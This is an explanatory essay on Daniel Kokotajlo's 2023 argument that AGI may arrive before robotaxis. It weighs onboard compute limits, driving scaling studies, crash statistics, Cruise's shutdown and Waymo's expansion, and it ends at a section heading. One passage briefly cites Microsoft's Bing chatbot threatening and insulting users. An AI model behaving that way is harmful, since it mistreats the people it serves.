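# Kokotajlo's argument that AGI may be easier than robotaxis

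## The claim, its definitions and the inference it challenges

Daniel Kokotajlo posted the short essay "AGI is easier than robotaxis" on LessWrong, a web forum about AI and rationality, on 13 August 2023. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a program that can do any intellectual job a person can, may arrive before robotaxis, or driverless taxis, are widely used. Kokotajlo is a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and later founded the AI Futures Project, a research group. He is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI development, which he discussed with Luisa Rodriguez in a September 2025 interview, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*.

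Kokotajlo labelled the post a "hot take" written in one hour and left commenters to show how well it held up. After readers disliked it, he added a note at the top conceding that it was probably "too hot and sloppy" and restating his point. He argued that people start from the belief that AGI is a grand challenge, far harder than mundane technology such as self-driving cars. He thinks they assume this because AGI excites them more than robotaxis do, without having compared the difficulties at all.

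In the title, Kokotajlo ranks AGI as easier than robotaxis, but in the note he argues only that no one has justified the opposite ranking. This much weaker claim could be right even if robotaxis arrive first.

### Two definitions

Kokotajlo defines AGI as a computer program that works as a "drop-in replacement for a human remote worker" but is "better than the best humans at every important task" that remote workers can do. He credits the wording to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. His definition of robotaxis requires "at least a million fairly normal taxi rides a day" to take place "without any human watching ready to take over". The words "fairly normal" exclude rides in special tunnels, such as those of Elon Musk's Boring Company.

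Both definitions set a high bar, but the one for AGI concerns ability and the one for robotaxis concerns quantity. A program that outperformed every programmer and accountant but could not manage a long project would not count as AGI, while a program with no skill at physical work could. Even if a car drove flawlessly, the robotaxi definition would not be met until somebody had built enough of them. At twenty rides per car per day, a million rides a day would take 50,000 cars, and in August 2023 Kokotajlo guessed that about 500 were in service, at certain hours and within fixed zones. Meeting the robotaxi definition therefore depends much more on factories, capital and permits than meeting the AGI definition does, which makes AGI more likely to come first even before difficulty is considered. When a reader asked why he had picked a million, Kokotajlo answered that he had chosen the number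 "not particularly carefully", as a sign that robotaxis had become a regular, profitable business with no catch.

Another commenter pointed out that the AGI definition covers designing a robotaxi, including its software, because people can do that work remotely. So if humans can create robotaxis at all, a few AGIs could design one and send the plans to a factory. On these definitions, AGI can arrive before robotaxis by at most the time it takes to manufacture the cars and get permission to run them, unless nobody with an AGI wants to make robotaxis.

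In the comments, one reader also argued that the race was already over, because robotaxis were "already here" and spreading through several countries, while AGI was "nowhere close". Kokotajlo replied that if he pointed to GPT-4, OpenAI's best language model at the time, the reader would list reasons why it did not count as AGI. He would agree with them, and would add that what Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was doing in San Francisco was just as far from the old dream of robotaxis. The reader disagreed, saying that GPT-4 completed text and had no drive to do anything, whereas a Waymo car took a passenger from one place to another with no driver, which was exactly what people had always pictured. Kokotajlo countered with AutoGPT, software that lets GPT-4 browse the web and run code in pursuit of a goal, and the conversation ended in irritation.

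Kokotajlo was right to ask for consistency. Anyone who counts a limited service as "robotaxis" should let some limited success count as AGI. But under these looser definitions, robotaxis had the better claim to have come first, because a Waymo car did all of a taxi driver's driving within its zone, while GPT-4 in 2023 did not do the whole job of any remote worker.

The phrase about a human "ready to take over" mattered as much as the million. Soon after the post, commenters showed Kokotajlo figures for Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors, whose cumulative driverless miles were growing about tenfold a year. He calculated that his threshold might be reached in 2025, wrote that robotaxis were "easier than I thought", and called it unclear which would come first, though he gave even odds of AGI by 2027. Then the *New York Times* reported that Cruise had employed 1.5 operations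 workers per vehicle, who stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kokotajlo returned to his first opinion and said such a fleet was "not robotaxi material". Kyle Vogt, who had led Cruise, objected that the cars *requested* help at that rate and did not always get it. One participant in the LessWrong version of *If AGI is imminent, why can’t I hail a robotaxi?*, a later discussion of the same subject, pointed out that Vogt never gave the rate at which help arrived. Cruise has since shut down.

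### The shape of the argument

Kokotajlo separates two routes to either technology. On the direct route, where companies build the technology themselves, he sees two large advantages for AGI. The first is that a car limits the size of the neural network it can carry (the adjustable numbers in which a modern AI system stores what it has learned), while the owner of a data centre can buy more chips. The second is that mistakes in driving can kill people, while mistakes in typing call only for an apology. He then looks for a similarly large advantage for robotaxis. The strongest he finds is that AGI needs many more skills, some of which are probably harder than anything in driving. He offers an answer to this but admits that he is not confident in it. He later named network size as his main argument.

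On the indirect route, companies first automate AI research, then use the much faster research to build whatever they like. Kokotajlo thinks this is the default path, and that a company in that position would choose AGI over robotaxis because the incentive is much larger. The indirect route could make the title's claim true even if every comparison on the direct route failed.

### Christiano's lost bets

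Self-driving cars were already a well-known cautionary tale for AI forecasters. In July 2023, shortly before Kokotajlo's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told his own version in an essay, "Self-driving car bets".

In early 2016, Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride sharing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets, because everyone disagreed with him. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016, but below 50% by 2018. By the deadline, the only clear success was Phoenix, where Waymo's service had perhaps met the bar in 2022. San Francisco was close. Christiano mentioned that the pandemic had set ride hailing back, but he did not blame bad luck. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field, and had given too little weight to experts who knew of barriers they could not easily explain. He wrote that on the same evidence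 he would now say 30–40%. He thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

Some of his lessons contradict the usual account. He did not remember a time of wild optimism: almost everyone he talked to had thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars had thought it was crazy. He had underestimated the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough", which he expects to be large throughout machine learning. He also resolved to trust sceptical starting assumptions somewhat more, but only somewhat, because losing an even-odds bet does not teach a person very much. He warned against treating reliability as the bottleneck for every use of AI, because most jobs are unlike driving.

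He ended by forecasting a 30% chance by July 2033 of "transformative AI", meaning systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. That is about the chance he thought he should have given self-driving cars. He found it striking that people who had worked on self-driving thought 30% was too high, whereas the AGI researchers he most respected thought his 30% for AI was too low. Self-selection doesn't easily explain the difference. People who expect AGI soon are the most likely to work on it, but the same is presumably true of driverless cars, and the engineers working on those thought 30% was too high.

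A commenter asked Christiano for a new robotaxi forecast. His median was 2.5 more years until the public could hail a robotaxi in ten of the fifty largest US cities, and 3.5 years if the service had to cover more than half of a city's commutes. He had raised both numbers within a minute of posting them, and told readers to judge from that how stable they were.

The first of these medians was about the end of January 2026, which was nearly right. On 24 February 2026 Waymo took its first public riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, which brought its commercial total to ten metropolitan areas, according to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *Waymo robot taxis now running in 10 US cities* (2026) lists the earlier six as Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Miami, Atlanta and Austin.

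Riders in the four new cities needed an invitation, however, and "a member of the public" suggests something more open. Waymo dropped that requirement place by place:

| Date in 2026 | Areas that Waymo opened to anyone with its app |
|---|---|
| April | Miami, Orlando |
| 25 June | Nashville |
| 4 August | Dallas |
| 21 August | Houston |
| 14 October | San Antonio, San Diego, Tampa |

The source for the April opening is Waymo's *Florida's New Way to Ride* (2026). The sources for the June, August and October openings are company notices such as Waymo's *From the road* (2026) and, for Houston, Taylor's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to anyone with the app in Houston* (2026). Counting the five areas that needed no invitation before April, Houston is the tenth. But Christiano specified the fifty largest cities, and Orlando, counted without its suburbs, is probably too small to be among them. Without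 Orlando, the count reaches ten with Waymo's October announcement. His median was therefore between one and nine months too early. The condition of the original bet, which asked for any ten cities, was met about three years late. One accurate median, which he had just changed, is little evidence about his method, but it is evidence against the common view in 2023 that progress in self-driving had stalled.

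### If AGI is near, where are the robotaxis?

In December 2023, with Cruise's cars off the road, Bouchard (2023) turned the cautionary tale into an explicit argument in *If AGI is imminent, why can’t I hail a robotaxi?* It began from the intuition that driving is a narrow skill, which should need far less sophistication than AGI. No company had reached Level 5, the engineering standard for a car that can drive itself wherever and whenever a typical human could. Bouchard asked how likely it was that Level 5 would still be unsolved in 2023 if AGI were to arrive by 2030 or 2035. One would expect Level 5 to be one of the easier problems, solved early in AI's progress from video games to everything else.

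Some readers disputed the evidence. One replied that he and anyone else in San Francisco, Phoenix, Wuhan or several other Chinese cities could hail a robotaxi, and that politics and regulation held robotaxis back elsewhere. This is a fair correction to the title of Bouchard's post, but it does not affect the argument, because a service confined to a few cities is well short of Level 5.

The intuition that driving is the easier task is easier to challenge. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that computers have often done well at what people find hard, such as chess and algebra, and badly at what people find effortless, such as seeing and walking. The usual explanation is that natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement, so they feel easy even though they take an enormous amount of processing, while abstract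 reasoning is recent and feels like work. On this account, how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how hard it is to automate. Christiano drew on this in his essay, arguing that driving consists largely of perceiving the world and reacting quickly, and could easily be as hard as being an engineer or a scientist. The paradox removes a reason for thinking that driving is easier, but it doesn't show that driving is harder. Kokotajlo claimed about the same in his note.

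Bouchard was aware of this, and rated it "highly plausible" that driving is close to an AGI-level problem. Bouchard also listed five other ways the intuition could be wrong, two of which came from Kokotajlo. Bouchard called the limit on a car's computer the most plausible objection, but wondered why Tesla did not fill a car's trunk with chips to see if that worked. Bouchard found the objection that cars cannot learn by trial and error only "somewhat plausible", because Tesla's customers already let the software make mistakes and correct them.

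Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows why these objections matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives near AGI a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7, and then learns that robotaxis have been slow to arrive. The rule multiplies those odds by the ratio of the probability of slow robotaxis if AGI is near to the probability of slow robotaxis if it is not.

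- If slow robotaxis are half as likely in a world with near AGI, the odds fall to 1.5 to 7, and the 30% becomes about 18%.
- If they are 0.9 times as likely, the odds fall to 2.7 to 7, and the 30% becomes about 28%.

Slow progress on robotaxis is evidence against near AGI only to the extent that it is less likely if AGI is near than if it isn't. The ratio of those two probabilities matters, however surprising the slow progress is in itself. Kokotajlo's premises push this ratio towards one. If cars are held back by the size of the computer they can carry and by the fear of fatal crashes, they will be held back whether or not AGI in a data centre is a few years away. The ratio is probably still somewhat below one, because better training methods would tend to appear earlier in a world with near AGI, and some of them would help cars too.

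The ratio also depends on what "near" means. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment on Bouchard's post that the end of 2035 was twelve years away. Twelve years earlier, neural networks were a backwater, and AlexNet, the image-recognition program that made them popular, did not yet exist. A new branch of AI could develop in that time, so a world that gets AGI in 2035 need not have looked close to it in 2023. Byrnes meant this only as an argument against confident scepticism. It gives much less support to Kokotajlo's even odds on AGI by 2027, which was only four years away, so that forecast depends almost entirely on his two claims about what makes cars a special case.

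## Computers in cars and in data centres

Kokotajlo's first premise rests on the finding that larger neural networks tend to perform better. A language model's errors fall predictably as its makers increase its parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), its training data and its compute (the amount of calculation that goes into it). A company can therefore improve an AI that runs in a data centre by adding chips, but a car's computer has to fit inside the car and run off its battery, and the company has to pay for one in every car.

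In the post, Kokotajlo estimated that networks ten times larger would add tens of thousands of dollars to the cost of a Tesla and reduce its range by 6%. He called a hundredfold increase "completely out of the question for at least a decade". He expected the compute behind language models to grow a hundredfold within four years, and he attributed roughly half of all past progress in AI to growth in compute.

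### The estimate of power and cost

He had worked out these figures in a comment on Christiano's essay, after another reader doubted that a chip could matter much compared with an electric motor. He assumed that a Model 3's battery held 55 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and would last ten hours at an average of 30 mph. Tesla's chip drew 36 watts, so it would use 0.36 kWh in that time, or about 0.65% of the battery. Ten times the power would take 6.5%, and a hundred times would take 65% and leave the car "crippled". He then wondered whether money was the real constraint. He guessed that a chip cost $5,000, in which case ten times the hardware would add $45,000. He warned that all of this "could be totally confused".

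The 65% is too high even on his own numbers. He held the driving time at ten hours, but a car with a 3.6-kilowatt computer would empty its battery sooner. Driving takes about 5.5 kilowatts on his figures, so the battery would last about six hours and the computer would use 40% of it. The result also depends on speed, because a slow car runs its computer for longer over each mile. If the car needs the same energy per mile at every speed, the computer's share of the battery is:

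| Average speed | 36 watts | Ten times the power | A hundred times the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 1.3% | 12% | 57% |
| 30 mph | 0.7% | 6% | 40% |
| 60 mph | 0.3% | 3% | 25% |

A city taxi belongs near the top row, but it can recharge between rides, and at 15 cents per kWh a 360-watt computer costs about five cents an hour to run. The $45,000 also matters less for a taxi than for a private car, because at twenty rides a day for five years it comes to about $1.20 a ride. Cruise was already running cars that cost $150,000 to $200,000 each, according to the *New York Times*. A hundred times the hardware would add $495,000, or about $14 a ride, which no taxi company could absorb. So Kokotajlo's prices rule out a hundredfold increase but not a tenfold one. He partly recognised this, and suggested in the same comment that Tesla might be making a strategic mistake by not going up one order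 of magnitude.

He also assumed that chips would not improve. If the compute available per watt and per dollar doubles every three years, a carmaker gets ten times as much in a decade for the same power and price. A hundredfold gain in that time would need a doubling every eighteen months, or a tenfold gain in chips combined with ten times the spending. Finally, he assumed that compute rises in proportion to the number of parameters. It usually does, but engineers can store each parameter less precisely, process fewer camera frames per second, or design a network that uses only some of its parts at a time.

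### Ants and mice

Kokotajlo added that a network small enough to run in a Tesla might never drive as well as a person, however long it was trained. He said such a network was about the size of an ant's brain, and that ants "bump into things all the time".

The comparison treats a parameter as the counterpart of a synapse, a connection between neurons that changes strength with learning. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. An ant has perhaps 250,000 neurons, so at the same ratio it would have about 90 million synapses. On this comparison, a network with a hundred million parameters is about the size of an ant's brain, and one with a billion is about ten times that size.

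This measure is a very poor guide to ability outside driving. OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote fluent English in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, less than 0.2% of the number of synapses in a human brain, which has roughly 100 trillion. An ant also needs its brain to walk, smell and forage, and unlike a self-driving system, it has not been trained on millions of miles of traffic.

A commenter on Bouchard's post compared operations per second instead. Tesla's older computer, Hardware 3, managed about 70 trillion a second, roughly 0.1% of the commenter's estimate for a human brain and about the same as a mouse. The commenter thought that a car must anticipate what other road users will do, and that cats, at about 2% of the human figure, have the least computing power of the animals that can do this with prey or each other. On that scale a car would need something like Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip.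 This argument at least gives a reason why driving should need a certain amount of compute, but both the threshold and the figure for the human brain are guesses. After seeing Cruise's growth figures, Kokotajlo conceded that the ants seemed to be "driving cars fairly well these days".

### Why a chatbot can be larger

In December 2023 Kokotajlo pointed Bouchard to his post after Bouchard asked why robotaxis were still so rare if AGI was near. Bouchard then asked why the need to make ChatGPT subscriptions profitable did not limit GPT-4's size as tightly as a car's hardware limits the size of its network. Kokotajlo answered that people were paying for GPT-4, although it was far too big for any Tesla. He added that a lab can build a larger model and hope that it pays for itself, as GPT-3 and GPT-4 had done, whereas Tesla cannot load a larger model onto cars whose hardware won't run it. He called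 the idea of rebuilding the cars with 10 to 100 times the computing power "laughable", although a few months earlier he had thought ten times might be worth trying. He told Bouchard to imagine how stupid GPT-4 would be if it were the size of GPT-2, from 2019. He wrote that onboard compute was his main argument and that the others, including the one about learning from crashes, were weaker.

Much of the difference in cost arises because a data-centre chip serves one customer after another all day, while a private car's computer sits idle for the twenty-odd hours that the car is parked. This applies less to robotaxis, which work most of the day. Response time is a firmer limit, because a chatbot's user will wait several seconds for an answer, while a car at 30 mph travels 13 metres in one second. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes using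 models that interpret both images and language to reason about odd scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, but reports that they are too slow for real-time control.

Bouchard's idea of a Tesla with a trunk full of chips would make no commercial sense, but a single prototype could show whether a much larger network drives better. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told the podcast Cheeky Pint that his company instead starts with a large model in the data centre and specialises it into three "teachers": a driver, a simulator and a critic that judges driving. Each teacher then trains a smaller, faster "student". The student driver goes into the car, where it can drive in real time without a connection to the data centre. Waymo's cars can therefore benefit from a bigger data centre without carrying bigger computers, though a student usually performs somewhat worse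 than its teacher.

Kokotajlo also compares two different quantities, since the hundredfold increase he forecast for language models was in compute, while the tenfold limit he gave for cars was in parameters. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) summarises the best-known rule for allocating training compute, which is to increase parameters and data in equal proportion. Under this rule, a hundred times the compute requires only about ten times the parameters. Driving companies also train their networks in data centres, so they can make the same increase in compute, and they would need a network of the size that Kokotajlo thought expensive but possible.

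### Lasers in place of computing power

Kokotajlo based his estimate on Tesla, which drives with cameras alone, although Waymo was ahead of it in driverless service. Another commenter on Bouchard's post pointed out that Waymo's cars carry lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The commenter argued that this made the task easier than a human driver's, because the driver's "eyes are laser rangefinders". Tesla's low-resolution cameras made it harder, like driving with poor eyesight and no glasses. The commenter suspected that Tesla's computers were too weak, but doubted that neural networks were holding Waymo back. The commenter thought Waymo was more likely limited by the cost of its sensors and computers, a large remote-support staff, or too much fear of a single death.

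Waymo's later accounts support this. The company says lidar captures the shape of the car's surroundings to the millimetre, and its detailed maps leave the onboard computer free to work on what has changed. Dolgov described a car in San Francisco that slowed for a pedestrian hidden behind a bus. Laser pulses had passed under the bus and picked up a faint trace of moving feet, which the software recognised as a person about to step out. A larger network could not have found those feet in camera images that did not show them. Lidar used to be expensive, but Dolgov said that Waymo's sixth generation of hardware costs a fraction of what the fifth did, about as much as a high-end driver-assistance system.

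### Onboard computers since 2023

Tesla has since made its driving network about ten times larger at no extra hardware cost to owners of its newer cars, where Kokotajlo had expected a cost of tens of thousands of dollars. It released version 15 of its driving software, FSD, on 22 November 2026. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that the network grew from about 1 billion to about 10 billion parameters, according to *马斯克称特斯拉FSD v15实景视图仅动用AI4芯片一个TRIP加速器一半算力* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The larger network runs on AI4, the computer already in those cars, which has about five times the compute of Hardware 3. AI4 also has room for a separate model with 1 billion parameters that draws the street for the people in the car, according to Seyfferth's *Musk erklärt, wie Teslas Reality View entsteht* (2026).

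His prediction about a hundredfold increase looks much safer. A network with 100 billion parameters would fill 100 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. Tesla's AI4 computer has 32 gigabytes. According to Electrek (2026), the upgrade Elon Musk described in April 2026 would raise that to 64, with only about 10% more compute. Older computers also limit which software cars can run. Fortune (2025) reported that the latest version of FSD at the time worked only on cars with the newer hardware.

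Kokotajlo forecast a hundredfold increase for data centres by August 2027. OpenAI and its rivals mostly keep their training compute secret, but outside estimates for Grok 4, which Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, are around 25 times the figure for GPT-4. Steady growth towards a hundredfold increase would have reached about nine times by then. He was right that data centres would pull ahead of cars in raw compute.

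It is hard to tell whether the extra parameters made Teslas drive better. The company claims a 25-fold drop in critical interventions by drivers but, as Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, does not give the baseline. Musk had also promised "a complete overhaul of the software architecture" for version 15, according to an earnings-call transcript from Equibles, so any improvement may come as much from the new design as from the size. In April 2026 he admitted that the small network was improving so fast that the large one had not caught up, as Tesla North's *Tesla FSD v15* (2026) reported. If size had been the main obstacle, the small network should have stopped improving.

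### Do larger driving models drive better?

The most careful published test is *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), in which Waymo researchers trained 84 networks with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters on 447,000 hours of human driving. Each network learned to predict eleven seconds of movement by cars, cyclists and pedestrians from the previous five seconds. The researchers then adapted the networks to plan a car's movements along a given route, and let them drive in a simulator for thirty seconds at a time. They counted a run as a failure if the car crashed or travelled much more or less distance than a human driver had. Failures fell steadily as training compute rose. The researchers enlarged the networks and the training data together, so the result does not isolate the effect of network size.

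For the same amount of training compute, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that driving takes more spatial reasoning and less stored knowledge than language does. They conclude that more training can directly improve the software in the car, because the networks are small enough to run there. This difference in size is the strongest evidence against Kokotajlo's premise that driving needs large networks as much as language does.

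The best size still grows in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.63. With a hundred times the compute, it would be about 18 times larger, which would give the largest network in the study about 2 billion parameters. Tesla already runs a network with five times that many, but it also has to interpret camera images. Waymo's test networks received a list of objects that other software had already identified. The gains also flattened at the largest budgets. The researchers suspect that limited data and simplified inputs caused this, but they could not rule out a limit on how well anyone can predict traffic.

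Other studies find gains from size, but on measures further removed from driving. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) reports that models which predict driving video kept improving from 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. In *MOJITO*, Cheng et al. (2026) raised a driving model's benchmark score by adding layers. But better scores do not always mean better driving. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) found that designs which do well against recorded traffic often fail once the model's own actions change the scene. Their own lightweight model completed 72.7% of the routes in a simulated test, and improved strongly with more data. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes an existing driver-assistance model that could follow a lane but could not turn at an intersection. Further training made it competitive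 in simulation, without a new vision system.

### Waymo's case against a shortcut

In August 2026, Waymo advised using fewer, larger models and said that it benefits from the same scaling laws as language models. But Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, said that better AI alone would not produce a safe driverless car. He told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*) that even models with "trillions of parameters still hallucinate", and that a car cannot refresh the page and try again. Waymo had tried systems that turn sensor data directly into steering commands, but found that they did not meet its safety standard on their own. It therefore uses separate software to check that every path the main system proposes respects physical limits and traffic law.

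Waymo has a commercial reason to say this. As Axios notes, a high safety bar favours the company with fifteen years of testing, and rivals such as Tesla are betting that better AI will make up for Waymo's head start. But Dolgov's account of one experiment gives the claim some independent support. Waymo's researchers trained a general image-and-text model to output a driving path. He said it drove "pretty darn well" in normal conditions but was orders of magnitude short of what a car needs to drive without a human. If a large general model can already handle ordinary driving and fails on rare events, then Kokotajlo probably ranked his premises in the wrong order, and the consequences of mistakes separate driving from office work more than the size of a car's computer does.

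## The cost of mistakes

Kokotajlo's second premise, which he called the "stakes advantage for AGI", is that companies cannot let robotaxis learn by crashing, that most of a remote worker's mistakes do no lasting harm, and that regulators restrict driverless cars far more than they restrict AI development.

Kokotajlo illustrated the difference in stakes with a thought experiment. If cars and people were indestructible and bounced off each other, as in a video game, he thought robotaxis would probably exist already. Trips might take 20% longer because of collisions, but they would be much cheaper. Conversely, if companies had to close any chatbot that threatened or insulted more than ten users, Microsoft would have had to close its Bing chatbot, and every other company would have had to close its own.

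The indestructible cars drive no better than real ones, so the example is a good argument that people demand far more reliability from cars than from chatbots. It is a weaker argument that AGI is easier. Kokotajlo defines AGI as a program that beats the best humans at every important remote task, and mistakes can also do serious harm in some of those tasks, such as reading X-rays or maintaining a bank's software. He wrote that failures in remote work are catastrophic only in a few very rare cases, but an AGI by his definition has to handle those cases too.

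### Learning without crashing

Kokotajlo compared robotaxi companies with DeepMind, the Google laboratory whose program AlphaStar learned the strategy game StarCraft II by playing an enormous number of games. He wrote that developing a robotaxi was like training AlphaStar if the whole project had to end after the tenth loss. He acknowledged that robotaxi companies can train in simulation and on recordings from real cameras, but still thought they were at a big disadvantage.

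When Bouchard objected that Tesla's customers already correct the software's mistakes, Kokotajlo replied that this produces the wrong kind of data. Most of it shows customers taking over from the software without a crash, and a little shows customers crashing while driving manually. He doubted that Tesla had even a hundred examples of its software causing a crash. He called interventions a very poor proxy for danger, because nervous drivers take over all the time and the vast majority of interventions are unnecessary. The customers' own crashes are more informative, but he thought learning from someone else's mistakes is never as good as learning from one's own.

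That left simulation as the main hope, provided that what the software learns there carries over to real roads. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning module of Autoware Universe, a free self-driving program, in about 6,000 runs in simulated traffic. Even with perfect information about its surroundings, it crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as a human driver. Simulation supplies plenty of crashes to learn from when a program is that bad, but a program as good as an average human would crash only once in about 540,000 simulated miles. Its engineers would have to create dangerous situations on purpose, and could easily leave out the ones they had not thought of.

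Kokotajlo also overstated how often driving mistakes kill. He wrote that when a robotaxi "messes up, there's a good chance someone will die". According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the United States had 6.73 million police-reported crashes and 36,560 crash deaths in 2018, or one death for every 184 crashes. Many robotaxi collisions are milder still. Waymo estimates that both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph in 41% of the collisions it reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A company can therefore learn from many small collisions before its first serious one.

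### How many miles prove a car safe

Because deaths are rare, a company's cars must drive a huge number of miles to prove that they cause fewer of them. Suppose human drivers have *r* deaths per mile. A fleet with the same rate would drive *n* miles without a death with probability e^(−*rn*). That probability falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so a fleet with no deaths must drive about 3/*r* miles before the company can say with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower than the human rate.

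The American rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*. The federal estimate for 2024 was 1.2. At that rate, the required distance is 250 million miles with no deaths, about 395 million with one, and about 525 million with two.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can show much sooner that its fleet is safe in terms of injuries. The table applies the same formula to the human crash rates that Waymo uses for comparison, which cover ordinary streets in its cities. For deaths, the table uses the national rate.

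| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no such event | Waymo's rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 0.67 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 0.29 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 0.01 |
| Death | 0.012 | 250 million | not given |

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. People have died in crashes involving its cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The national rate counts deaths regardless of blame, and by this standard Waymo has not yet driven far enough to prove that its cars are involved in fewer of them. The evidence on serious injuries is already strong. Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers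 would have had about 58. A fleet that causes far fewer serious injuries very probably causes fewer deaths too. The main exception would be a failure that affects many cars at once, such as a faulty software update, because years of good data would not help predict it.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compiles these figures itself from crash reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. It compares them with police records of crashes by human drivers in the same cities, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Because drivers do not report every crash, Waymo adjusts the human figures by assuming that 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records. It makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably makes human drivers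 look slightly safer than they are.

The company's researchers have published earlier versions of this comparison in peer-reviewed journals. A 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues, the latest version that *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes, covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, published an outside check in July 2026. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses reports that driverless-car companies filed from 2021 to 2024. Researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these crashes over about 50 million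 miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) puts the rate at 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, its rate was 4% higher than the human rate. Streetsblog NYC (2026) suggested that inconsistent standards for what counts as reportable might explain the San Francisco figure. The two analyses nearly agree on injury crashes, which leave less room for judgement. IIHS found 81% fewer and Waymo found 82% fewer.

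Both results apply only to Waymo, on roads it has chosen. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' caution that Waymo's cars travel only on urban streets the company has mapped in advance. Its competitors do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Crash reports also rarely cover other failures, such as blocking an intersection or delaying an ambulance.

### Cruise's crash and Waymo's

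On 2 October 2023, seven weeks after Kokotajlo's post, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision, and the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. General Motors, which had been spending an average of $588 million a quarter on Cruise, abandoned the robotaxi business in December 2024.

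Cruise's downfall fits Kokotajlo's prediction in that a leading company's decline began with one crash in which nobody died, but the crash was not the only possible cause. California's regulators also accused Cruise of withholding that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and the company later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators. Its owner had reason to worry about the cost as well. We can't know how Cruise would have fared if it had disclosed everything at once.

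Waymo has kept operating after serious incidents. In December 2025 it recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, but it continued to carry passengers. In August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). That crash began much like Cruise's, yet Waymo opened its Houston service to everyone about two weeks later. Kokotajlo thought a company could survive a death "only once or twice", if at all. That now looks too pessimistic for deaths that other drivers cause, though a death that was plainly the software's fault would be harder for a company to survive.

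### Work that can be done again

A remote worker can usually correct a mistake, which lowers the reliability an AI needs on each attempt to do the same work. If an AI gets a task right 90% of the time, and its attempts are independent, three attempts will all fail only once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). A program that is far too unreliable to drive can therefore be reliable enough for office work, provided somebody notices each failure and asks for another attempt.

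Suppose instead that the checker misses one failure in five. The AI then delivers faulty work about 2.2% of the time, more than twenty times as often as in the ideal case. Further attempts won't help because nobody knows they are needed. A computer can check a mathematical proof or a sum almost perfectly. Market forecasts and legal advice are much harder to check because their faults may take years to appear. Another attempt also doesn't help once an AI has deleted the only copy of a file or sent a confidential document to the wrong person.

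Repeated attempts at a task may also all fail for the same reason. If an AI's 10% failure rate includes 5% of tasks that it can never do, three attempts will still leave about 5% of the work undone. Results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, suggest that this happens. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes with a given probability, based on how long a skilled person would need. It first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at nearly five hours for a 50% chance of success but only 27 minutes for 80%. Newer models can do longer tasks, but the gap between these two figures is still relevant. If a model were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of work, its 50% horizon would be about three times its 80% horizon. For Opus 4.5 it was more than ten times as long, which suggests that the model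 found some tasks hard for reasons other than their length. Repeating those tasks would help less than it would if each attempt failed independently.

### The long tail at work and on the road

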